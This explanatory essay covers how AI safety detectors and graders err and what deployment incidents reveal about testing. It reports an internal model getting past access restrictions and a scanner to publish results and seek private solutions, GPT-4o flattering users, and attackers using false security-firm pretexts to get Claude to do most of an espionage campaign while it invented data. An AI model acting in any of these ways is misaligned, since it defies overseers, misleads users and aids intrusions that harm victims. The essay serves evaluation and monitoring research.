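Detectors can give different results even when the input is easy for them to process. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three detectors on the same 258 conversations. OpenAI's tool flagged 2% of the labelled material, Google's ShieldGemma 1%, and Llama Guard 3 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", which covers medical advice and so includes much of what a therapist normally does. Without that category, Llama Guard would have flagged about 3%.

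Judged against Llama Guard's labels, the other two detectors would appear to miss nearly everything. Some of the low recall in ToxicChat could also come from differences in what counts as harmful. The researchers based their labels on published academic definitions of undesired content, which may differ from the detectors' definitions, and they counted jailbreak attempts whose text looks harmless.

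Combining labels creates further disagreements. WildGuard's test data has separate labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that reducing these to a single verdict loses information. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the model refuses, detectors might reasonably disagree about whether to flag the exchange.

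### How a grader's errors affect the results

Benchmarks and traffic studies also rely on graders to decide which responses are harmful, and these graders make the same kinds of mistake. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared the verdicts of four model graders with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar missed between 5 and 20 violations for every false alarm, depending on the prompt. Its safety filter also blocked it from judging many of the responses that violated human rights, so leaving out the unjudged responses would remove a disproportionate number of harmful ones.

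A grader's errors change the measured rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a grader catches 70% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. On a benchmark where 20% of responses are harmful, it flags about 14%, so the model looks safer than it is. In traffic where 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, the same grader flags about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of those are false alarms. Someone comparing the two results would conclude that harm is about 130 times as common on the benchmark as in traffic, when it is actually 2,000 times as common.

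Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for these errors. An evaluator has people label some of the responses, uses them to estimate the grader's recall and false-alarm rate, and then solves the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

In one of their examples, about 200 human labels are enough to place the true rate within a range of ten percentage points. That range may be acceptable for a benchmark, but it is far too wide to measure harm that occurs once in 10,000 responses. In the traffic example, an evaluator who estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.9 in 1,000 instead of 1 would get a corrected rate more than twice the true one. An estimate of 1.1 in 1,000 would give a corrected rate below zero. For rare harm, it is usually better to have people check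 every flagged case, which removes the false alarms but does not find the harm the detector missed.

The correction can also fail if the evaluator measures the grader's error rates on one kind of input and applies them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that this mismatch matters most when the grader is weak. The denominator of the fraction above is then small, which magnifies any error in the numerator. According to the same paper, using one set of error rates for two models can also bias the comparison between them if the grader misses one model's mistakes more often.

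Comparisons between curated and raw inputs face the same risk. Suppose a model's responses are harmful on 10% of short test inputs and 15% of long real ones. If a grader catches 90% of the harmful responses to the short inputs and 50% of those to the long ones, with no false alarms, the measured rates will be 9% and 7.5%, so the real inputs will seem safer even though they lead to harmful responses more often. An evaluator can guard against this by having people label a sample of responses to each kind of input and measuring the grader's recall separately for each.

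Random misses matter less than systematic ones when the evaluator wants to know whether a model has a capability at all. If a model produces ten working exploits and the grader has an independent 50% chance of detecting each one, the chance that it misses all ten is about 1 in 1,000. But if the grader can't detect exploits of that kind, it will miss all ten, and the evaluator may conclude that the model can't write them.

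## Failures first seen in deployed systems

When a test's inputs never elicit a kind of harm, or its grader can't recognise it, the developer may first learn of the problem from an incident in real use. An account of one incident can be good evidence that a model is able to do something, though it is poor evidence of how often that happens. AI companies have published three such accounts that describe their earlier testing in enough detail to ask why it missed the problem. The tests may have lacked the right inputs, stopped too early, given the model too few tools, or left out what some users were trying to do.

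### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use inside the company, but paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed.

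Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often looked for a way past it. In one case it was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, and published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

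In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When an automatic scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's older safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, and each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

Not all of these failures appeared in deployment. The public submission happened during an internal benchmark run meant to measure how well the model could train another model, not whether it respected limits. A reader of a post by thezvi pointed out that a day later OpenAI disclosed another security incident from a model evaluation, this one involving Hugging Face.

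The input was a fairly ordinary task with two conflicting instructions, which any evaluator could have written. The length of the run probably mattered more, since the model would have behaved well in a test that stopped after ten minutes. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The model needed tools and real access to the outside world as well. No user had asked for or wanted the result.

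It is unclear whether the new model was more capable than its predecessors or only more persistent. OpenAI says that earlier models found no weakness in the restrictions but also gave up sooner. They might have found one if somebody had made them continue.

### Turning an incident into a test

OpenAI used the failures it had seen to build new evaluations. It gives few details of how, but the billing example illustrates the work involved. Suppose the agent has used the password from the log to get into the production database. An evaluator could then:

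1. Restore the session to the moment before the failure, keeping the early instruction, the log and the failed command.

2. Replace the real database and password with harmless copies that work in the same way.

3. Decide what counts as a failure. "Used this password" is easy to check, while "used access that the developer had not granted" covers more but requires judgement.

4. Run the old model many times to learn how often it fails, then do the same with the new one.

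5. Vary the files, wording and type of restriction, and keep some versions out of training, so that the new model can't pass just by having learned this case.

The fourth step is necessary because the original failure may have been rare. If the old model fails in 5% of repeats, a new model that is no better would pass 30 runs in a row about 21% of the time. The evaluator would need 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

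A test built this way starts from a real situation and can keep details that an evaluator writing from scratch would have left out. OpenAI reports that improving its models on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, though it gives no figures. Before restoring access, OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each change contributed to the safer behaviour.

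OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

This replay measured how well the safeguards caught misbehaviour in familiar situations, not how often the model would attempt something similar in new ones. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its original action, because of chance and imperfections in the reconstructed environments.

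OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed, but it doesn't say how many sessions this covers. If there were 1,000 independent sessions and the monitor missed nothing, the rate of serious circumvention could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the 95% upper bound from the rule of three).

thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but argues that it treated the symptoms. He doubts that the model had simply forgotten its instructions. In his view, its drive to finish the task overrode them, and the same drive will produce failures that the new monitor was not designed to catch.

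His objection is stronger against OpenAI's new evaluations than against its training to improve the model's memory for instructions. Better memory could help in situations quite unlike the original incidents, and OpenAI says this training kept the model aligned through longer runs. The new evaluations, like OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, were built from past failures, and Challenging Prompts missed the rise in extremist responses. A test built from an incident can show whether a developer has fixed that failure and close variants of it, but it can't cover a failure that nobody has seen.

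### The update that users liked

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

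Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed datasets, covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of real users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

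The safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday.

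The A/B test used real conversations, so a lack of realistic inputs can't fully explain this failure. The test misjudged the responses, because flattery would look like an improvement if users enjoyed it and clicked the thumbs-up button. The update had also added a training signal based on the same kind of feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal probably amplified the problem.

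The length of the trial may have mattered too. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone might like an encouraging answer but later regret acting on it.

OpenAI says people had also begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Test questions from that earlier period could have included too few conversations in which agreeing with the user does harm.

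The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. OpenAI agrees that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. But it has not published how often testers have a vague feeling that something is wrong with a model that turns out to be fine. If they have such feelings about most updates, their doubts about this one would have been much less informative.

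The update made GPT-4o flatter users more often, though earlier versions could presumably do so too. OpenAI didn't publish the rate for either version, so the size of the increase is unknown. Deployment simulation might have revealed the increase by running both versions on the same real prefixes, but only if the graders or the audit had treated excessive agreement as misbehaviour.

### An espionage campaign and earlier cyber tests

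A case of deliberate misuse comes closest to testing the strong claim, that some capabilities appear only on raw inputs. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

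The attackers had built a framework that divided the work into small tasks and gave them to Claude. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In its shorter account of the case, Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. The company estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own, so the figure describes Claude's share of the activity, not of the difficulty.

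Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data, including login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its claims, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic does not say which version of Claude it was. Its newest models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, so their published tests are the natural comparison. For Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on security puzzles in which the model must find and exploit a planted weakness. Anthropic counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

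| Type of challenge | Opus 4 solved | Sonnet 4 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Insecure software on a server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Anthropic also tested Opus 4, but not Sonnet 4, on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, using specialised attack software. It reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. It concluded that neither Claude 4 model showed "catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain".

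Anthropic ran only automated evaluations of Opus 4.1 in August and considered the government testing of Opus 4 still relevant, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 public challenges, and Opus 4 solved 16.

Irregular, an outside security company, also examined the Claude 4 models. Its *From Scripts to Strategy* gives the same numbers of solved challenges as Anthropic's results, 31 for Opus 4 and 25 for Sonnet 4, but out of 48, or 65% and 52%. Anthropic's categories add up to 58 challenges, which would lower the success rates to 53% and 43%. Irregular found that small setbacks could make the models lose track of their original goal, and that coherent long-term planning remained difficult "without extensive scaffolding". Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) described the same weakness in July, two months before Anthropic detected the campaign.

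The attackers supplied a framework that tracked progress across sessions and controlled when the attack moved to the next stage, so Claude didn't have to manage the whole plan. They relied overwhelmingly on standard, publicly available security tools rather than new methods of attack.

Opus 4's success on easy challenges may have been a better guide to the danger than its failures on hard ones. By Anthropic's published difficulty ratings, it solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones. A group that can run many simple attacks at once might not need a model that solves the hardest challenges, so the overall score of about half could understate the danger.

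Tools and the users' aims seem to explain more of the gap than the form of the inputs does. The attackers also had to get past Claude's refusals, so they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and presented each task as routine technical work. The deception helped determine whether Claude would use skills it already had. In Anthropic's earlier tests, refusals had not reduced the models' scores.

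### Whether the earlier tests were wrong

Anthropic's conclusion about the Claude 4 models concerned catastrophic risk, and a handful of intrusions doesn't clearly contradict it. The company's threat models for Claude 4 had also included a similar danger, in which skilled attackers used specialised software to run many more operations in parallel. By the time Anthropic disclosed the campaign, its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months.

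Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 about two weeks after detecting the attackers. CyberScoop reports that the model consistently outperformed Sonnet 4 in the company's tests, but that Anthropic still found "a critical gap" in its ability to carry out mostly autonomous operations from start to finish. This seems to conflict with the campaign, in which an older model had apparently done most of the work. Both can be true if "start to finish" excludes operations in which people choose the targets and a purpose-built framework coordinates the steps. In that case, the test result was a poor guide to what an attacker with such a framework could achieve.

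The strong claim requires that serious elicitation had failed, but Anthropic's published tests from before the campaign include no comparable attempt, in which a similar framework worked against dozens of targets for days. Other results suggest that better elicitation would have revealed more. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 could make no meaningful progress on five of nine simulated networks without a specialised toolkit. Anthropic also describes a simulated attack from summer 2025 in which Sonnet 4 switched to another method when its first one failed, a kind of persistence that Irregular had found unreliable.

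The campaign therefore supports the weaker claim that the published tests measured many of the necessary skills but did not show what a well-resourced group could do by combining them. Real use did add active defences, which the simulated networks lacked. Evaluators can legally test an attack on a real organisation only with its consent.

Later cases make it unlikely that the campaign depended on one unusually capable group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the same way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including individuals. Publicly available software now provides much of the scaffolding. Evaluators can use it too, which should make future tests closer to what attackers do.

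### Missing counts, comparisons and logs

None of these companies published a count of all the relevant uses, so outsiders can't calculate how often the failures occur. Five incidents in 10,000 long sessions would be a very different problem from five in ten million. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable it found, not typical misuse.

A company can also count only the incidents it notices. Anthropic found one case of misuse involving its Fable and Mythos models, an attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs. That could mean the safeguards work well, fewer attackers had access to the models, or Anthropic's detectors missed some cases. thezvi makes a similar point about OpenAI's long-running model. Such models mostly seem to get past restrictions to report finished work, which makes them easy to catch. Models that got past restrictions for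 other reasons might leave no public submission to find.

Case reports also usually lack a comparison group. Measuring how much Claude helped the espionage group would require knowing how many organisations the same people could have broken into with the same tools but no AI. OpenAI's account includes a partial comparison, because earlier models had given up on the public submission. The best opportunity for a comparison was the A/B test of GPT-4o, in which two versions of the model went to similar groups of users at the same time, but nobody used it to compare sycophancy.

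Outsiders can't check most of the claims, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, because they have no access to the logs. The account met with public disagreement, as indicated by the headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands in total at the peak, often several per second. An outside reader could not have worked out the right number.

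Companies have good reasons not to publish such logs, which may contain victims' data and working attack methods, but they could let an independent reviewer read them in confidence. This would be especially useful because a company may want to play down an incident to avoid embarrassment, or exaggerate it to advertise how powerful its model is. According to thezvi, OpenAI did not promote its July report on its official social media account because it worried that people would see it as hype.

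### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can look for unknown failures by giving a model to a small group, monitoring what happens and widening access only if nothing serious goes wrong. OpenAI did this with its long-running model. It recommends combining tests with limited deployment and the ability to pause. After the sycophancy episode, it also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

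In an invented example, a model does something dangerous in 1 in 20,000 sessions, and the developer's monitor catches half of the cases.

| Stage | Sessions | Cases expected | Chance that the monitor catches at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Volunteers | 100,000 | 5 | 92% |
| Everyone | 10,000,000 | 500 | almost 100% |

If the developer stops after the second stage, about five cases will have occurred instead of 500. The developer doesn't have to predict which input will cause the failure, but someone has to recognise the failure when it happens. The A/B test of GPT-4o was also a small release to real users, but it failed to stop the update because its measures counted users' approval as a good sign.

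The calculation assumes that people use the model in the same way at every stage. Employees and volunteers are unlikely to attempt espionage, so even a very large number of their sessions could include no attempts. A criminal can also wait until the model is available to everyone. To find dangerous capabilities that depend on a user's aims, the developer still needs specialists who try to misuse the model with tools at least as good as an attacker's.

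A model can cause harm before it is released. When only OpenAI had access to its long-running model, the model published its result, and closing the submission did not undo the disclosure. A model that might get past its restrictions needs strong monitoring from its first internal run, including runs that the developer regards only as benchmarks.
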